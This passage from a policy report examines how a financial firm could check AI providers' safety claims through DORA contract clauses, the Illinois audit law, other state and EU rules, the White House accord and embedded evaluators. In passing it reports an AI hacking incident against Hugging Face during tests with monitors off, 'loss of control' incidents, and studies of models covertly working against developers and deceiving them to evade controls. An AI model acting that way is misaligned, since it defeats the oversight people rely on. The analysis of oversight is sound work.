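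A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. An insurer's claims handling surely qualifies. But if the model only drafts letters and staff could carry on without it, the insurer might reasonably decide that the model doesn't support a critical or important function. The insurer makes that assessment itself, and would be tempted to reach the same conclusion in less clear cases if it wanted to avoid a hard negotiation.

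A 2024 European Commission regulation that adds detail to these rules allows firms to share an audit with other customers of the same supplier. Firms may also use certificates and audit reports from the supplier, such as SOC 2 reports, but for critical or important functions they can't rely on those alone over time. They have to check that the reports cover the systems they depend on, and keep the right to request a wider scope or carry out their own audit.

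Suppliers have prepared for these demands. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* and Cloudflare's *EU- Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* match each company's existing terms to the clauses in Article 30. AI companies can do the same. DeepL, which sells machine translation, has a *DORA Addendum* that covers technology requirements, termination and cooperation, but leaves audit rights to the data processing agreement. A buyer should check that the audit rights in such an agreement extend beyond personal data, because those in Article 30 do.

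### Direct supervision and the cloud companies

EU regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the regulators chose these suppliers, starting with the contract registers that financial firms keep. They designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quotes an Irish central banker who expects an AI firm to join the list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, the director of joint oversight, also thought AI companies were likely to qualify, but gave no timetable.

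A bank that buys directly from OpenAI must get the Article 30 clauses from OpenAI, which no EU financial regulator yet supervises as a critical supplier. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon, its audit rights and the regulators' oversight apply to Amazon. Anthropic is at most a subcontractor, and the bank may depend on whatever rights Amazon has secured against Anthropic. Google develops and sells its own Gemini models, but the critical-supplier designation covers its cloud business, and Google DeepMind builds the models.

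### Could a bank's auditor examine capability tests?

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) mainly treats frontier models as tools that help attackers find and exploit flaws faster. The authorities encourage financial firms to patch sooner, monitor continuously and check their supply chains. They also expect their 2027 examinations of critical suppliers to cover AI-related threats. None of this involves checking whether a developer kept to its capability thresholds. Goodwin expects customers to ask providers about "governance of model development and deployment", which is closer to such a check, but a provider can answer without showing evidence.

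The audit rights in Article 30 concern the service the bank buys. Direct supervision has a similar focus. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* reported that regulators would examine whether suppliers' risk management keeps their services resilient. Britain's parallel scheme excludes the suppliers' wider operations, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

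A bank's auditor could therefore examine the filters on the bank's account, the procedure for switching models and the incident records. The auditor could probably also test the barrier that protects the bank's data from the provider's research systems. METR did not test that barrier at OpenAI after the July attack.

A bank's case for seeing a provider's capability tests depends on the capability. A model that hacks well could break into its developer's own network, so a bank can plausibly say it needs to know how the provider measured that ability and contained the model. The bank has almost no case for seeing biology tests, since a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't affect whether claims get paid. Providers would probably resist both requests, and Article 30 doesn't clearly settle whether a bank is entitled to the hacking tests.

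### The US government's clause

The US government has even more buying power but has used it for a different purpose. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal contracts for large language models to include two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If a supplier breaches the clause and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of taking the model out of service.

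This clause gives the buyer a remedy, while DORA mainly gives it access. Neither makes a provider's capability thresholds part of the contract. An agency that negotiated no terms of its own would be in much the same position as the insurer, because OpenAI's standard agreement gives government customers only the rights other customers have, except where the law prevents this.

### A reporting schedule for the insurer

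The insurer could add to its contract a short schedule that combines access with a remedy. The table lists five clauses for it.

| Clause | Evidence | Claim it reaches | How a provider could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned framework: the contract attaches a dated version | The text and its hash | Precision, in part | Attach a text too vague to breach |
| Threshold decisions: a signed notice for each model the insurer can use | Test results, pass marks, required safeguards and the version tested | Testing, and part of identity | Sign two lines that cite "holistic judgment" |
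| Lapsed safeguards: notice within 72 hours | Start and end times from a tamper-evident log | Safeguards and disclosure | Monitor so little that it never learns of a lapse |
| Shared auditor: access to raw results, logs and decision records | A report to all participating customers | Testing, safeguards, identity and disclosure | Narrow the scope, or supply selected records |
| Suspension and exit: no penalty after a breach | Written confirmation that the insurer can stop using and paying for the service | None directly, but it gives the provider a reason to honour the other clauses | Dispute every breach until the contract runs out |

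With OpenAI, the schedule belongs in the signed order form. Under the 2025 agreement, a signed order form overrides the other documents and is exempt from most later updates. Terms in a customer's own purchase order have no effect. OpenAI's service terms also include a clause giving them priority over the customer's agreement, so the schedule should expressly override them.

With a pinned version, the officer knows which text applies, but a vague threshold is still vague. The schedule could require the provider to state in advance how it interprets unclear passages. To give a customer such a statement before February, OpenAI would have had to say whether a High rating for hacking always required misalignment safeguards. Because frameworks also change for good reasons, the pinned version should be a minimum. The provider could replace it after 30 days' notice, and the insurer could end the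 contract if the new version was weaker.

The threshold notices should include models the provider judged to be below a threshold. For example, a notice about GPT-5.2-Codex might have shown how narrowly the model missed the High threshold. The signature also matters because, if the schedule makes each notice a warranty, a false test result is a breach of contract, which is easier to prove than misrepresentation.

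EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report many personal data breaches to regulators, so providers already know how to meet such a deadline. The weak point is when the 72 hours start. Suppose again that a filter failed on 9 August and came back on the 23rd. If the 72 hours start at the failure, the provider must tell the officer by 12 August. If they start when the provider becomes aware of the failure, and an engineer first reads the log on 30 August, the provider can wait until 2 September and still comply. The schedule should therefore require automatic checks every hour and say that the provider counts as aware once a check fails.

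The clause should also list the safeguards it covers, including those on the provider's internal models. A clause limited to the service the insurer buys would not have required OpenAI to report that its monitors were off during the July hacking tests.

Customers who share an audit should agree on its scope and let the auditor report any refusal of access. Otherwise the provider could show the auditor complete records for two models and omit a third.

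Exit rights can be expensive to use. Under the 2025 OpenAI agreement, a customer that ends the contract early without cause immediately owes the rest of any minimum commitment. The schedule should state that a false notice, a late notice or a refused audit counts as cause. It could also require the provider to pay for the switch, as the US government's remedy does. Even with these terms, an insurer that needs six months to move its claims work can't credibly threaten to leave in 30 days unless it keeps a second model tested and ready.

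### Objections from providers

Providers can object that test results, pass marks and decision records are trade secrets, and that some would help an attacker. This is a good reason to keep hacking and biology tests out of a notice that thousands of people will read. The notice can give an overall result and the pass mark, while the shared auditor sees the rest under a duty of confidentiality. If even a score would reveal too much, the auditor could say only whether the model was above or below the mark.

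The security objection is stronger for lapsed safeguards, because promptly notifying every customer could alert attackers. The provider could tell the auditor within 72 hours and tell customers once the filter is working again, or by a fixed deadline if the repair takes longer. In the August example, the auditor would know by the 12th and the officer shortly after the 23rd. She would learn of the lapse later than she wanted, but far sooner than from a report published every few months.

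A provider makes one threshold decision per model and can send every customer the same notice. This answers another objection providers can raise, that they can't negotiate with thousands of customers or follow a different framework for each. Similarly, pooled audits under DORA let one inspection serve many customers. Pinning each contract to a version of the framework is harder, since customers who signed in different months would hold different versions. A provider could follow the strictest version still in force, or move everyone to a new one and let customers who object leave.

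Another objection is the real risk that providers who can be sued over their frameworks will write weaker ones. A company that now promises to halt development at a certain level might promise only to "consider appropriate measures". Limiting the remedy to notice, refunds and exit would reduce that temptation, because the provider would lose some revenue but wouldn't face an open-ended claim for damages. It would also somewhat weaken the deterrent against breaking the framework.

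A small insurer that accepts the standard terms online has little chance of getting any of this alone. A large bank might get much of it, especially if it can point to Article 30, and smaller firms could negotiate through an industry group. Buyers could also learn something from a provider's willingness to accept a penalty that they couldn't learn from a free statement. Suppose the schedule promises a refund of three months' fees, or $150,000, for each safeguard lapse that the provider fails to report. If a careful provider has a 5% chance of such a lapse in a year, a careless one has a 50% chance, and every lapse is discovered, the promise costs the careful provider an average of $7,500 a year and the careless one $75,000. If only one lapse in five is discovered, those costs fall to $1,500 and $15,000, and the careless provider would probably sign too, to win a contract worth $600,000 a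 year.

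## The annual audit required by Illinois

A legislature can order an audit of an AI provider for all its customers, including small insurers that have little hope of negotiating one themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law to do so. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

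The insurer's risk officer should be able to learn from the audit whether her provider followed its safety framework. But the provider writes that framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document to comply with the law and another for their voluntary commitments.

### Which developers, and from when

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework and an audit.

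Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

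Federal policy could still interfere with the audit requirement. Illinois passed the Act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An executive order of December 2025 raises the possibility of federal lawsuits against states over their AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act also allows a developer to follow a federal law or guidance document instead, if it requires comparable outside audits and the state has designated it as equivalent.

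### What the auditor has to examine

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model files and the risks of internal use. Section 10 also covers the transparency reports, regular summaries to the state about internal use, and the ban on false statements.

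The Act's text requires a narrower audit than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor could do everything the Act requires without checking whether the developer reported an incident on time. The audit still covers part of incident handling, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

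The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff, query models or rerun tests. An auditor could argue that the Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" implies such work, but there are hardly any settled standards for auditing capability thresholds. On the AAL scale, an auditor who only reads documents would stay near AAL-1, while one who also samples logs, interviews staff and reruns tests could reach AAL-2.

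The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from Section 10, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The officer should read the part on methods first, because it will show whether the auditor looked at records of the filters or only at the policy on filters.

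### What customers will hold in 2028

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

The developer makes these redactions after the auditor has signed the report, so customers can't read the full text that the auditor signed. METR stated that the redactions in its reports left out nothing important to its conclusions, with a few noted exceptions. The Act doesn't require the auditor to make such a statement, but it doesn't prevent the developer and auditor from agreeing on one.

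Even state officials may not see everything. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and the same grounds for redaction apply if they ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

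The officer may well have no audit report in 2028. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report and doesn't define the period it must cover. Suppose the auditor examines calendar year 2028 and delivers the report on 28 February 2029. The developer then has until 30 March to publish it. If a required hacking filter failed in January 2028, the officer would read about it about 14 months later.

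In the meantime she will have the framework, a published justification for any material change to it, and a transparency report for each new model. Illinois requires the risk summaries in these reports to be machine-readable, which California doesn't, so the insurer's software could compare one model's summary with the next. All of these are the provider's own statements, although it can now be penalised for a materially false one. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks the disclosures and audits may help healthcare organisations choose and monitor AI tools, though the audits may not do so until 2029.

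### Who can act on a breach

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers that break their own frameworks as well as those that skip the audit. A company with just enough annual revenue to count as large, about $500 million, takes in $1 million every 17 and a half hours or so. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a leading developer, though a published finding that it broke its own rules might.

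The Act gives customers no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A published deviation could therefore serve as evidence in a contract dispute. It would help most if the insurer's contract let the insurer terminate without penalty over any material deviation in the audit report. Customers on standard terms could also use it as evidence, but they would still have to prove a loss to recover money.

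The officer can also report a critical safety incident herself, through a channel that Illinois must set up for the public. The definition is narrow, covering catastrophic harm and thefts of model files or losses of control that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A filter that was off for two weeks wouldn't qualify unless it led to one of these events. Whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify is arguable, since it happened during a test of hacking, not of deception. The state will keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting by January 2029.

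### California, New York and Virginia

Illinois took much of Section 10 almost word for word from California's SB 53. The California text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about that compliance, but it does not require an audit. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach (Governor of California, 2025) but has to find out about it first. The first public allegation of a breach, over OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group that had read two public documents. A breach that left no trace in public documents would probably come to light only through a whistleblower.

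New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts included an outside audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to review incident reports and risk assessments. The department can also write rules, according to Davis Polk.

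Officials in California and New York could also use the Illinois audits. If a developer uses one framework everywhere, which is the cheapest way to comply, a deviation reported in an Illinois audit would also be evidence of a violation there.

California has since passed two bills on AI auditors, which became law on 9 September 2026. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the law explicitly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. Under an earlier version, courts would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit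 is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law. Their reports must disclose any limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Illinois doesn't explicitly require this disclosure, but its auditors would do well to include it. In California, though, the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

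Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organisations, and to report by 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. A licence would show that an auditor was qualified, but the officer would still need a law or contract requiring her provider to hire one.

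### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU relies on a regulator instead of a compulsory compliance audit. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

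Developers that follow the safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. At least once a year, they themselves assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have kept to it. They normally also have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

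Firms that build on a model receive much less. The AI Act entitles them to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, technical requirements and training data. This information would help the insurer's engineers connect the model to the claims system, but it needn't include test results against a capability threshold or records of when filters were running. An insurer that only uses a finished product isn't entitled to any of this information. The Code calls for public summaries of frameworks and model reports only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and developers may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must keep the trade secrets it receives confidential.

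In Europe, unlike in Illinois, a firm that builds its own AI system on a provider's model can lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate the model. An insurer that builds such a system could therefore start an inquiry, though it might never see the evidence.

| | Illinois | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside compliance audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None | None |
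| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What a customer can start itself | An incident report | An incident report | An incident report | A complaint, if it builds on the model |

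The EU's maximum penalty for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a single violation.

### An audit against the company's own rules

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The main objection is that the auditor verifies compliance with rules the company wrote for itself. The Act requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to thresholds but doesn't specify where thresholds should be set or how precise they must be. For example, an auditor could have checked whether xAI met its old limit on dishonest answers, but xAI replaced that limit with an "overall judgment", which an auditor could hardly ever find it had breached.

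A developer can also change its own rules during the year. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. It could arguably weaken a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish the change on 1 July. The auditor might then find no deviation. A court might decide that the published version of the rules binds the developer until it publishes another, but the Act doesn't clearly settle this.

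Having two frameworks makes the problem worse. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, and it covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate and voluntary because its view of best practice may go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it. This is reasonable, since a company would probably make fewer promises if all of them had to be legally binding. But if Anthropic takes the same approach in Illinois, the auditor will check the compliance framework and needn't check whether the company followed the better-known policy. OpenAI's customers face the same difficulty with its *Frontier Governance Framework* and *Preparedness Framework*.

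Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how much a voluntary document can change. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals didn't, and that a single company might not manage some of the strongest safeguards alone. Those are serious reasons, but they don't help an officer who had relied on the old commitment, and an Illinois audit wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping it.

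Section 10 gives the auditor one basis for examining what a developer says under its voluntary policies, because it forbids materially false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they are made. If Anthropic reported under its voluntary policy that a filter had run all summer when it hadn't, the auditor could treat that as a deviation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. As in a claim for misrepresentation, a broken promise about the future is harder to treat as a false statement.

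Defenders of the Illinois approach can reply that audits make even weak rules checkable. An auditor can establish whether a promised test took place, whether its results arrived before the release decision, and whether the required filters were running on launch day. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had substantially complied and to explain any material deviation.

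They can also argue that a legislature would write worse technical rules than the companies do, because its rules would soon be out of date. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a limit based on that test could no longer distinguish Astra from a model that is even better at hacking. The Act's own figure of 10²⁶ operations has a similar weakness. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of those models will fall outside the law.

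This is a good argument against putting benchmark scores in a statute, but it doesn't explain why a company's own thresholds should be vague. Illinois could have let developers choose their thresholds but required each one to be precise enough for two competent auditors to reach the same verdict. Companies could still update their thresholds, and the audits would show much more.

### Choices left to the auditor

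Even with a precise framework, two Illinois audits could differ greatly in value. Homewood and colleagues suggest approaches ranging from minimalist to comprehensive for each decision in a compliance review, including which sources to use, how to rate compliance, what to disclose and when to conduct the review. The Act only partly settles some of these matters.

An auditor could read only the release approvals, or compare them with raw test results, system logs and interviews. Only the logs would show whether the filters were running at the time of the release. An auditor has a strong case for obtaining the logs under the right to "reasonably necessary" materials, but the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to request them.

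The rating is harder because a hacking filter that was off for two weeks was still on for 96% of the year, and an auditor might fairly call that substantial compliance. The report would have to describe the outage only if the auditor considered it material. The officer would learn more from a separate verdict on each commitment than from one overall verdict, especially if the auditor could answer "impossible to determine" when the wording was too vague. Such an answer would also pressure the developer to improve the wording.

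A developer that expects every lapse to become public may be less open with its auditor, which is one reason to allow redactions. If the auditor writes the verdicts separately from the technical evidence, the developer can redact the details of a jailbreak without removing the finding that a safeguard failed.

A review before each release could prevent a breach that an annual audit would only report afterwards. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra in seven months, so by the time an annual report appears, the insurer may have moved to a model that the auditor never examined. Reviewing every release would cost more and could delay urgent improvements, including better safeguards. An auditor already retained for the year could instead check the few releases that cross a new capability threshold and leave the rest for the annual report. The Act allows this but doesn't require it, so the insurer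 would have to ask for it in its contract.

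## The White House accord and the independence of auditors

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, but Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have promised to arrange them sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The insurer's risk officer could therefore see an auditor's report on her provider in 2027, if the provider chooses to show her one, but she would have to judge how independent the auditor was.

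### Four commitments and their deadlines

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

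The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports those that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in December. (Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX instead.)

| Commitment | Deadline | The least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | A plan, then standards that the company wrote itself |
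| Internal checking team | 31 December 2026 | Appointing the team |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | A signed contract |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | An attempt to hold one meeting |

The auditor may start work before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, but even a basic AAL-1 audit might not be finished by then. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for completing an audit.

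The accord also leaves out much of what would make an audit useful to a customer. It sends the auditor's findings to the board committee and doesn't require the company to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Desai, the Schellman chief executive, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. It also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

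Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A hacking filter with a very loose trigger level meets that test if the company intended that level. None of the four commitments mentions a safety framework or a capability threshold, so an auditor could help the officer with her claim about safeguards without telling her whether the provider placed the model on the correct side of a threshold.

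Supporters can fairly answer that the accord is a first step, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and the text allows for later laws. The accord also gives the officer a reason to ask any of the six signatories who its auditor is. She has less basis for asking Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

### Who the auditors are

Ten days before the accord, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to carry out third-party safety evaluations, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Accenture's evaluators are to be embedded, meaning they work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four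 firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these assessments support its commitments under the accord.

| OpenAI's assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold some information |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
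| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Most of these limits come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The six-week limit comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

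In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Depending on the task, it also offers them source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than outside testers usually get. Still, the terms seem to fall short of Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

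None of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, is to check whether OpenAI followed its capability thresholds, so the officer couldn't base her statement on the resulting research, any more than on METR's earlier reports. That research may well be valuable for learning whether OpenAI's models deceive people and whether its monitors detect the deception.

### How independence fails

An auditor that depends on a company's money has a reason to please it, even when the money is for other work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but their firm would lose business if customers lost confidence in Claude.

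The audited company usually chooses the auditor too, so an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may not get the next job. The company can also influence the result by setting the audit's scope. In September, OpenAI published a list of areas it wanted assessors to examine, along with principles that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely allow time for repairs, but if the report describes only the repaired system, the officer may not learn that the insurer used the faulty one for three months.

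California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company named its assessors. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Even a good assessment could miss most of these incidents if it focuses on one training run.

A company can also limit what the auditor sees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, is quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as saying that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Embedding auditors in the company gives them that access, but they may make friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in the same article, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

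Auditors can also end up judging their own work. Desai warns about firms that review controls they helped design. Goodfire's role at OpenAI comes close to this, because it will help debug models during training. That engineering is useful, but it would make Goodfire a poor choice to certify later that the training went well.

Finally, the company may be able to edit the findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators should have the right to publish, and that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This is better than an unlimited right to redact, but Anthropic would still decide what counts as proprietary, and Edwards expects such decisions to be political and commercial.

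### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the week of the accord, and two of them publicly linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability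 to monitor its agents' reasoning.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and hadn't been able to get the access removed.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

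Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and Korbak said the company had put nothing in writing. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but six weeks later METR was one of OpenAI's four assessors, which is some evidence against the worst interpretation of the dismissals.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a cautious employee might now say less to an auditor. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, Apollo's terms require the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knew that a filter had been off in August and had read about the dismissals would have good reason to keep quiet. A written rule on what staff may tell an auditor would help protect employees and the company's secrets.

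### A few dozen organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models. The six companies have all promised to hire an auditor by the same date. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. Many people with that expertise have worked for the companies or know people who do.

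METR's case shows how hard it is to avoid every tie to AI companies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments but still depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, which let readers discount its findings if they think they should.

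Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio agreed to test Astra's biology abilities in five business days, but it received only four and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

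Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the rush to the companies having all the bargaining power. More evaluators would not necessarily get more time, because a company could replace one that insisted on 20 business days with a model. This explanation is more convincing than a shortage of evaluators, which doesn't fully account for the rush. If each of the six companies released a major model every two months and gave a biology team 20 business days with each one, the work would take 720 team-days a year, or about three teams working full-time.

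### The argument from credit ratings

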